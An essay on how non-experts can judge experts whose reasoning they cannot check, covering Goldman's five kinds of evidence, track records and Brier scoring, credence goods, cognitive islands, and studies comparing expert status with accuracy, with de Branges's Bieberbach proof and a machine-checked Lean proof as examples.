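# Judging experts by reputation and track record when their reasoning cannot be checked

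## What does it mean to be unable to check an expert's reasoning?

Patients, judges, investors and government ministers regularly act on the advice of people whose reasoning they cannot assess. They rely instead on the adviser's reputation and track record. Philosophers treat this problem as part of social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied parts of it, such as how far a good record reflects ability.

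Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian policy makers, describe the task as deciding who to believe when one cannot judge what to believe. They trace it to specialisation, since nobody has the time or the aptitude to master every subject that parliament deals with. Australia's House of Representatives considered fewer than 30 pieces of legislation a year in its first five years. Between 2008 and 2012 it averaged 220 a year, and the subjects now include greenhouse gas storage and nuclear terrorism.

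### The proof of the Bieberbach conjecture

The problem is easiest to see in mathematics, where the whole argument is on paper and a reader with enough skill and patience can settle whether it is right. In early 1984 Louis de Branges, a mathematician at Purdue University, finished a proof of a conjecture that Ludwig Bieberbach had made in 1916. The Bieberbach conjecture concerns functions that map a disc of radius one into the plane without sending two points to the same place. Such a function, suitably scaled, can be written as z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, and Bieberbach guessed that the size of the coefficient aₙ never exceeds n. Mathematicians had confirmed this only for the second to the sixth coefficients before de Branges's proof covered all of them.

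Many mathematicians did not believe Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. They could have had any of the following doubts without reading the manuscript. *The Bieberbach Conjecture* (Zorn, 1986) connects the scepticism with incorrect proofs announced earlier. *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (Purdue News, 1984) reports that one of these had appeared in a Soviet journal, and that people generally expected a subtle error to turn up in the new proof too. In 1964 de Branges had also announced a result that he could not substantiate, and he told the journalist Karl Sabbagh that his colleagues never forgave it (*The Strange Case of Louis de Branges*, London Review of Books, 2004). According to de Branges (1985), in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, mathematicians had generally doubted the conjecture itself for odd coefficients from the nineteenth on.

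By coincidence, de Branges was due to visit Leningrad that spring on an academic exchange. I. M. Milin, who had posed a stronger conjecture that the proof also established, belonged to a seminar there on this branch of mathematics. For three weeks before the visit, another member, E. G. Emel'ianov, took the seminar through one of de Branges's earlier papers. The seminar then held five sessions in April and May, each lasting late into the evening. Purdue News reports that the participants, to their own surprise, became convinced. Emel'ianov was the first, and he found a variant of the argument that needed no background in functional analysis, the theory that had led de Branges to the proof. Milin accepted this variant. Checking the proof therefore required one member to translate it into terms that the others could follow.

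The seminar assessed de Branges's argument, while the doubters outside it went by who he was and by the failure of similar claims. The doubters were wrong in this case, and the number theorist Atle Selberg joked to Sabbagh that de Branges, after so many errors, had now committed "the mistake of being right." But they had grounds for doubt. When most announced proofs of a famous conjecture fail, an unread one is probably wrong, and checking it takes specialists weeks of work (several months, in Sabbagh's telling).

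Twenty years later de Branges posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. By then he had both a great success and failures on his record. Sabbagh found no evidence that any mathematician had read the new paper, though several were ready to dismiss it. Nikolai Nikolski, who had helped with the Leningrad check, thought that checking the new proof would need a team of enthusiasts and a very large grant. A reader of the magazine replied that Sabbagh had mistaken scepticism for ostracism, since de Branges had received six federal grants for his work on the hypothesis. Mathematicians never accepted the proof.

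### Plato's doctor and Hardwig's physicists

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds the problem in Plato's *Charmides*. In that dialogue, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. He argues that only another doctor could, because the test would be an examination on health and disease, which only a doctor could follow.

John Hardwig gave the modern version of this problem in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). Suppose an expert has good reasons for believing something, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does. The layperson still lacks the expert's reasons and might need years of training to acquire them. On a traditional view, a rational person believes only what their own evidence supports, so either the layperson is irrational to believe the expert or the view is wrong. Hardwig concluded that the view is wrong, because someone who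 insists on thinking everything through alone will often end up with worse beliefs than someone who defers to experts.

Experts face the same difficulty within their own profession. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. The experiment drew on several specialties and took more years of work than any one person has, and some of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. These physicists were therefore laypeople about most of their own paper and took one another's word for it. Hardwig saw only two ways to describe the result. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

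Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind", and Goldman objects to the word. If a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether a hearer should accept it surely depends on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Similarly, a driver resting in a parked car with eyes closed may hear someone describe the passing traffic, then look up and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, facts about the speaker change what it is reasonable to believe, even though the hearer examines no argument. In Goldman's terms, a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

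Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that an assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it, even without evidence about the speaker. Even if they are right, a hearer cannot believe two experts who contradict each other, and needs evidence about the experts to choose between them. Goldman considers five kinds of such evidence, including track records.

### What the layperson lacks

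In Goldman's account, being unable to check an expert's reasoning means that a layperson usually lacks some or all of the premises, is badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion, and does not know the counter-arguments or the replies to them.

De Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture shows how much can be involved in checking a premise and in seeing how it supports the conclusion. One premise was an inequality that Richard Askey and George Gasper had published in 1976 for unrelated purposes. De Branges did not know that anyone had proved it until a Purdue colleague, who was testing cases by computer, called Askey to ask. A reader who accepts the inequality still has to see how it supports the conclusion. De Branges built a version of the desired statement that changes with time. This version holds in the infinitely distant future and becomes the original statement at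 time zero, and the inequality ensures that it stays true all the way back.

Counter-arguments are the easiest to miss, because an argument may give no sign that an objection has been published elsewhere. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told Sabbagh that de Branges had "the wrong theory." That could sound like prejudice to a layperson who didn't know about the paper Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had published in 2000. It showed that the functions in question do not meet conditions that de Branges's approach required. This gave a mathematical reason to expect little of his new manuscript, though it did not refute the manuscript, which came later.

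A layperson may be unable to check an expert's claim even when it is stated in plain language. Goldman separates statements that a layperson cannot understand from those that a layperson understands but cannot assess. "This drug cuts the risk of a stroke by a fifth" is the second kind, since any patient can understand it but hardly any can tell whether it is true. Another cardiologist could at least compare the claim with her own opinions. A layperson has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to judge an expert by.

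### When checking is cheap

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but confirming them takes one multiplication, so we don't need to rely on the reputation of whoever supplied them.

Parts of mathematics now resemble this because of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's AI model Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so there was no paper for people to read, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

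A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the file is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, so nobody had to consider how often Alpöge or Claude had been right before.

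On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The draft proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil vouched for it by citing his colleague Brian Conrad, who had studied it for months: "I have great faith in Brian's judgement." A reader who took the draft seriously on that basis was trusting Vakil's opinion of Conrad and Conrad's opinion of the proof. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models.

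Machine checking leaves far less to take on trust than 940 pages, but it does not remove the need for trust. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, and in other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building checkers with proofs of their own soundness. An expert must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and anyone who cannot run the software depends on those who did.

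No such checker exists for a medical diagnosis, an economic forecast or a choice of which research to fund, but a layperson can often see how earlier ones turned out.

### Records and how to score them

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a field than most people do and has the skill to answer new questions in it. Being slightly more accurate than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which someone who knows all the evidence and everyone's opinion of it counts as an expert even if they get the main questions wrong. A layperson is anyone who cannot assess claims in the field without help, including a distinguished chemist reading about monetary policy.

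Reputation is what others believe about a person's competence, whether or not they have good grounds. A track record is the list of a person's past answers or decisions, compared with what happened. A person's reputation may not match their track record. By 1984 de Branges had published two monographs and more than sixty papers, but by his own account his colleagues remembered him for his error of 1964.

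A track record shows what happened after each of an expert's judgements, but usually not how the expert reached them. A surgeon can choose the right operation and the patient may still die, while a careless investor can make a fortune. Any result reflects both skill and luck, and the share of luck can be large. Only the skill would show up again on similar questions.

Forecasts make the clearest records, because the forecaster states a probability and the outcome later becomes known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who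 answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven occur. Their average squared error, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Another forecaster who gave 90% to the same events would score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50% every time.

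Exaggeration does not pay in general, either. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but states q can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. A scoring method with this property, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores a better 0.09. Even good forecasters get bad scores on individual forecasts. Someone whose 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will score 0.49 on about three of every ten, so one such miss is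 almost no evidence about competence.

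## What other evidence is there, and why does the track record come first?

Few experts state probabilities that anyone can score, so a layperson choosing between two of them usually starts from other evidence. Goldman compares this layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He suggests that track records may be the best of these.

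### Arguments

An expert's argument can give a layperson direct or indirect justification for believing the conclusion. The justification is direct when the layperson has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. For example, a plumber may say that a ceiling stain comes from the bath upstairs, because the stain spreads whenever someone takes a bath. The householder can watch the stain and follow the reasoning. Laypeople can seldom get direct justification in technical fields, for the reasons that made de Branges's proof so hard to check.

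Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform against each other. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a reply. A listener who cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound may still infer that the first expert knows the subject better and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls the first expert's advantage dialectical superiority and says he means more by it than debating skill.

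A layperson will find it hard to keep the two apart. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them too. He cites Scott Brewer, who has written on expert testimony in court, for the point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in adversarial trials. The philosopher Levy (2024) is harsher in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expecting a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

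Something like this seems to have happened on German television in January 2019. The EU's limit for nitrogen oxide in the air is 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and Germany had been debating whether to ban diesel cars from cities. The German Society for Pneumology had reviewed 400 papers and concluded that even lower concentrations harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signatories, mostly doctors. They argued that if the society were right, smokers would die within months, because they inhale vastly more of the gas. Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on the talk show *Anne Will*. Both men were professors, but Köhler was quick-witted and his argument appealed to common sense, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another.

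Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, points out that viewers could have learned more from Wikipedia. Wichmann researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, while Köhler, a hospital director, had never worked on them, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field shared Wichmann's view. Grundmann concludes that debating performance deserves hardly any weight. The case does show that the better performer can have less standing among researchers. Whether Köhler was also wrong depends on how strong the researchers' agreement is as evidence.

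### Agreement

American courts have long relied on agreement among experts. Under the test that governed from 1923 to 1993, they admitted scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in the field, and judges still consider general acceptance among other criteria. How much weight agreement deserves depends on how the experts reached it.

Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true. The expert says "yes" to a true claim with probability 0.8 and to a false claim with probability 0.2. A "yes" is therefore 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the earlier odds that the claim is true by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after hearing the expert. A layperson who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, after hearing "yes".

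If a second, equally accurate expert judges the question independently and also says "yes", the likelihood ratio becomes (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16, and the probability rises to 94%. But if the second person always repeats the first expert's answer, their "yes" is certain once the first expert has said "yes", whether or not the claim is true. It therefore multiplies the ratio by 1 and leaves it at 4, even though the follower is right 80% of the time, as often as the expert.

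Goldman states the general rule. Write H for the claim being true, X for the first expert saying "yes" and Y for the second expert saying "yes". Then

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The last factor measures what the second expert adds. It is greater than 1 only if, once the first expert has said "yes", the second is more likely to say "yes" to a true claim than to a false one. A second expert who agrees with the first only 40% of the time, but equally often for true and false claims, adds nothing. Someone who copies the first expert half the time and judges independently the other half adds a little, saying "yes" with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, which raises the ratio from 4 to 6.

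Counting the experts on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose a leader and a hundred blind followers say "yes", two independent experts say "no", and each of them is right 80% of the time. A layperson who began at even odds should end at 4 to 1 against the claim. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumber evolutionary scientists, a layperson should not side with them for that reason alone. He assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do.

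Vakil's announcement of Masullo's draft proof was a mild case of this. To the extent that Vakil relied on Conrad, a reader who already knew Conrad's opinion learned nothing more about the proof from Vakil's announcement.

Two experts can be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence if they reach their conclusions separately, for instance by running different experiments. They can also be independent enough if one listens to the other's reasons, looks for flaws the other missed, and finds none. The Leningrad seminar on de Branges's proof was independent in this second way. Its members followed his reasoning, but they would probably have rejected the proof if they had found a gap.

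Laypeople rarely know which experts have done this, so it matters what they assume by default. The epistemologist John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take ideas from the same few colleagues, even when they do not influence each other.

Levy adds that some dependence among scientists is healthy. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory will rightly lose confidence in a hypothesis that conflicts with it. How far scientists should defer to one another varies by field, and Levy thinks that only people with detailed knowledge of a field can tell when deference has gone too far. Determined dissenters, such as climate sceptics, can therefore accept that most scientists in the field disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink, which a layperson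 cannot easily rule out.

Experts may also agree on something that goes beyond their expertise. Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?*, written in April 2020, gives the example of epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns against COVID-19. They knew about infection, but recommending a lockdown also involves considering the economic and psychological harm of isolation and judging how to weigh it against deaths from the disease. Unanimity among epidemiologists would not settle those questions.

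### Credentials and appraisals

A layperson can also ask what other experts think of a particular person. Degrees, licences, prizes and university posts give a rough answer that anyone can look up. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental, so a credential is only as reliable as those fundamentals. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions, which valued credentials highly although, according to Dawes, there was serious scientific doubt about their members' expertise. Skill at teaching doesn't guarantee expertise either. Grundmann notes that people have successfully taught astrology and phrenology (reading character from the shape of the skull).

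Even in a sound field, credentials are mainly evidence of past work. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

Fileva still considers institutional credentials a layperson's best bet, though she accepts that they sometimes fail. Before other mathematicians recognised the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan, a stranger had no good reason to think him an expert, and some people get their credentials through bribes or nepotism. But a layperson usually has no better way to spot such cases. Her argument is about what laypeople can use, and leaves open whether higher-ranked experts are more accurate.

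A layperson who relies on credentials also needs a reason to trust the people who award them. Praise from a field's leading members will not help someone who doubts the whole field. When two camps disagree, each will have respected figures who vouch for its own side.

### Interests and biases

It is often easier to find out who pays an expert than how much the expert knows. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of analyses with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look like good value. Still, a reader who knows nothing else about two conflicting analyses has reason to trust the nonprofit-sponsored one more.

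A conflict of interest is a reason to trust someone less, but the absence of one is not evidence of competence, since many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. Both sides also often have something to gain. Climate sceptics funded by industry, for example, reply that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige. Levy does not think the two pressures are equal, but doubts that a layperson who is seriously unsure whom to trust could establish that they differ.

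Sponsors can also have influence without asking anyone to lie. Levy mentions that the tobacco industry paid for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking. These causes were real but very rare, and it takes some knowledge of the subject to see how such funding could mislead.

Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. A layperson who then checks whether the researchers agree, or what credentials they have, will be relying on the judgment of people with the same bias.

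### Claims that become checkable

A layperson who relies on an expert's arguments has to judge them or risk being taken in by a good performance. Credentials and agreement from other experts depend on those experts' judgment, and someone would first have to establish that they are competent. A track record avoids both problems if the layperson can see whether the expert's past answers were right.

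Goldman argues that laypeople may be able to check an expert's claim later even if they cannot assess it when the expert makes it. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Laypeople today could only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, laypeople can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has some way of knowing that they lack.

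Repairs work the same way. Few car owners know how to fix a dead engine, but all of them can tell when it starts. Goldman adds that the repaired machine or treated patient should recover faster than untreated ones. This matters because many illnesses pass without treatment, so a layperson can't judge a treatment just by watching one patient get better.

A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many that would fail. Nobody is likely to succeed at either by guessing, although lucky guesses are a problem with yes-or-no questions.

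A track record can support the other evidence. Credentials without any verified record behind them show only that some people approve of others, but once laypeople have verified some experts by their track records, they can put more trust in credentials. People trained by these experts have probably acquired some of the same knowledge and methods, and the experts' endorsement of colleagues they did not train is also some evidence of competence. Agreement within a group counts too if a layperson has reason to think that each member is competent, but only to the extent that the members are independent.

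In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes how this works for whole professions. He can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say about aeroplanes, but he can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. This gives him reason to trust the profession's standards, and therefore to take an engineer's licence seriously. Trust can also pass from one field to another. Outsiders cannot judge particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physicists.

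Trust of this kind weakens with each step. Some experts teach better than others or are stricter about whom they certify, and the safety of air travel is better evidence that engineers in general are competent than that any one of them is. Goldman also admits that laypeople only occasionally know the records of the experts they must choose between. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

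### Fields where outsiders see no results

Grundmann considers track records too limited to serve as a general method. Historians, mathematicians and philosophers do not make predictions as astronomers do, and many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where outsiders could not interpret the results. He thinks laypeople should start by trusting science as an institution. When science works properly, it selects competent people through training, open competition and criticism, so laypeople can follow the view most scientists share. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the process has broken down, as it did under Lysenkoism in the Soviet Union.

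This lets a layperson identify a wider range of experts, but the layperson still needs some reason to believe that science selects competent people. Its visible successes are probably the best reason. If so, a track record still comes first, but it is the record of science as an institution.

Nguyen's objection is harder to answer. He calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can recognise success in it, and "subtle" if they cannot. Particle physics is subtle, but its link to nuclear engineering gives outsiders an indirect test. A subtle field with no such link is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples. Someone with poor moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, and no other field gives them a way to test it.

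Nguyen does not claim to have proved that any field is completely isolated, and isolation is often a matter of degree. He mentions high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which was so hard for outsiders to check that it may have been effectively isolated for a time. A field can also become easier to check. Nguyen's examples of subtle fields include number theory, where he could not tell a good proof from machine-made nonsense, but a computer can now check whether a proof written in Lean is valid.

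Even on an island, where outsiders cannot confirm who the experts are, people who know something of the field can find others who know more. Nguyen imagines an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's considered views with new arguments. After thinking them over, the student usually finds the adviser's arguments better and changes their mind. The student therefore has reason to regard the adviser as the greater expert.

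The student's own judgement has to be fairly good for this to work. People with badly mistaken views will find the wrong advisers impressive, and the advisers will strengthen the mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that nobody in it has to be lazy or dishonest. Experts on a cognitive island also cannot settle public disputes, because people on each side will choose different experts. Someone who chose the wrong astronomer can discover the mistake when a predicted eclipse fails to appear. A cognitive island has no visible results that could expose a bad choice, so Goldman's method does not work there for a complete beginner.

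### Repairs that nobody needed

Sometimes people can see a result but learn little from it about the expert. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, describes a scheme in which buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying, and wine by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot be sure of even afterwards.

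Many expert services belong to this type, because the expert who supplies the treatment also decides whether the customer needs it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces sound brake shoes. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. Similarly, a patient recovers from the removal of a healthy appendix. A bad result can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at a check-up may start to hurt soon afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying the bill that the expert did unnecessary work or charged for work never done.

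Goldman's argument from repairs is limited because a car that starts again is evidence that the mechanic can fix cars, but not that the mechanic diagnosed the fault correctly. A mechanic who regularly replaces working parts can still satisfy many customers and earn a good reputation, because customers can only report what they have noticed.

Levy points out that a mechanic who recommends new brake pads twice as often as others may have customers who drive harder or on steeper roads, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that the diagnoses are false. To find out, someone would have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random. It is more practical to combine a mechanic's track record with evidence about the mechanic's interests. A mechanic who inspects cars for a fixed fee and sells no parts gains nothing from a false diagnosis.

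### Does it take expertise to use this evidence?

Levy agrees that all five kinds of evidence help distinguish good experts from bad ones, and that people already use them. Psychological research supports the second point. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess what others tell them. According to Mercier, people give more weight to sources that have been right before, to majorities, and to sources with an incentive to be accurate. They also accept a message more readily if it fits what they already believe.

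Levy objects that none of this will help someone who trusts the wrong people to begin with. Philosophers use the term epistemic trespassing for an expert passing judgement on a question in someone else's field, and they generally regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that in a lasting dispute, a layperson who decides whether scientists are too dependent on one another, or whether funding has corrupted them, is doing much the same with even less knowledge. In practice, people extend the trust they already have. Those who trust universities and scientific academies believe the experts those institutions endorse. Climate sceptics also check credentials and funding, but they start by trusting different institutions.

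Levy makes the same objection to track records, because in many public disputes the experts disagree about what counts as success. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from COVID-19, but they also slowed the economy, and it is hard to say how many deaths a slowdown causes. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If researchers cannot agree on the effects of an event years earlier, a layperson can hardly use those effects to judge anyone's predictions.

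Levy grants that some track records are easy to read, and suggests that disputes do not last long when they are. This is plausible, and it means that most continuing controversies are ones that track records have not helped to settle. Someone choosing a weather forecaster has much less difficulty, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows.

The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust, even on a contested subject such as climate change. Her first test is expertise. She ranks laypeople lowest, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, those who regularly publish research in it, and finally its leaders. The other tests concern conduct.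 Signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation.

The last of these shows how a layperson might judge a debate without judging its content. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist responds by describing a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the first speaker just repeats the original claim, any listener can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. But the test catches only crude cases. Anderson acknowledges that a speaker who falsely replied that two of the fossil animals were reptiles would pass it.

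Anderson also asks laypeople to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgement until there is one. To find out how hard this is, she searched Google for "global warming" and followed prominent links from the Wikipedia article, which soon led her to Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of scientific papers on climate. In it, 75% of the papers endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming or took it for granted, 25% dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position, and none rejected it.

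Her search shows that the evidence is easy to find, but it does not fully answer Levy, because it will persuade only readers who already have some trust in Wikipedia and scientific journals. It can also be hard to place someone on Anderson's scale. The physicist William Happer, for example, denies that humans are changing the climate. Levy notes that climate science needs physicists, so Happer's field does not clearly make him an outsider. A layperson could check whether he regularly publishes climate research, which is a condition for the higher ranks on Anderson's scale, but dissenters tend to say that journals keep them out.

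Anderson does not expect people to use these tests just because they can. She blames partisan media, social circles in which everyone votes the same way, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. Levy disagrees with this diagnosis, but also thinks that changing people's surroundings would do more good than giving them better instructions. When cities grew too large for buyers to know every seller personally, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the functions of personal reputation. Levy wants similar institutions for expert advice, so that experts who look trustworthy are more likely to be trustworthy.

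## Do reputation, rank and confidence go with accuracy?

Researchers can test whether experts who look competent are more accurate by asking experts of different standing the same questions, ones with known answers, and comparing their scores. In the studies below, experts often beat outsiders, but the most respected experts were hardly more accurate than the rest.

### How well experts judge one another

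Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, quarantine, ecology and related subjects. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to do on a test about the subject of the meeting. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

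The test had five to ten questions about quantities in the participants' own field. For each question, participants gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. They then saw one another's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Self-ratings and ratings by others had a correlation of 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The agreement was strong even in workshops where most people had never met and had heard only a one-minute introduction. People with long experience received most of the high ratings.

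Status had much less to do with accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.39 in favour of higher-status participants to 0.22 against them in the first round, and from 0.47 in their favour to 0.12 against them in the second. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find accurate people is to test them.

That conclusion is a little too strong for such small groups. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five to ten questions also give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which tends to hide a real relationship. Averaged over the six workshops, the correlation between higher status and greater accuracy was about 0.2 in both rounds. Status may therefore be a weak sign of accuracy, but participants agreed about status far more closely than its link to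 accuracy justified.

Participants would usually have done at least as well to ignore status and average everyone's answers after discussion. That average was about as accurate as the most highly rated person or better in every workshop but one, where that person was slightly more accurate. Discussion also improved the average participant's accuracy in all six workshops. In a group of 13 frog biologists and other ecologists, the higher-status members were slightly less accurate than the others before the discussion and more accurate after it, mainly because several of the most experienced people improved a lot. Experience may be more useful for weighing other people's points than for making a first guess, though 13 people are too few to settle that.

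### Professors and online workers

Academic rank and citations might be better signs of accuracy than a one-minute introduction, because professors earn them over many years from colleagues who have read their work. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested this with an experiment in which nearly 10,000 people recruited online pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The 18 versions of the task differed in how they motivated people. Some paid by the point, some gave money to the Red Cross, and one asked people to try as hard as they could.

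The two economists told 208 academics the average scores in three versions and asked them to predict the averages in the other 15. To prevent leaks, the economists did not look at the full results until the academics had answered.

The average score across the 15 versions was 1,941 points, and the academics' predictions missed by 169 points on average. Compared with assistant professors, associate professors missed by about 24 points more and full professors by about 16 points more. These differences shrank and became statistically insignificant after DellaVigna and Pope allowed for citations, field and experience with the online platform. The least-cited academics were the most accurate group, and academics who had published on the topic behind a version predicted it no better than the others. Senior academics did not seem to rush, since they spent as long on the survey as their juniors.

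The academics had expected something different. They thought that the 15 most-cited participants would be more accurate than the rest and that PhD students would be less accurate, and they were wrong about both. DellaVigna and Pope also collected predictions from students and from workers on the online platform:

| Forecasters | Average error of one person, in points | Error of the group's average forecast, in points | Correlation with the true ranking, one person | Correlation with the true ranking, group average |
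|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

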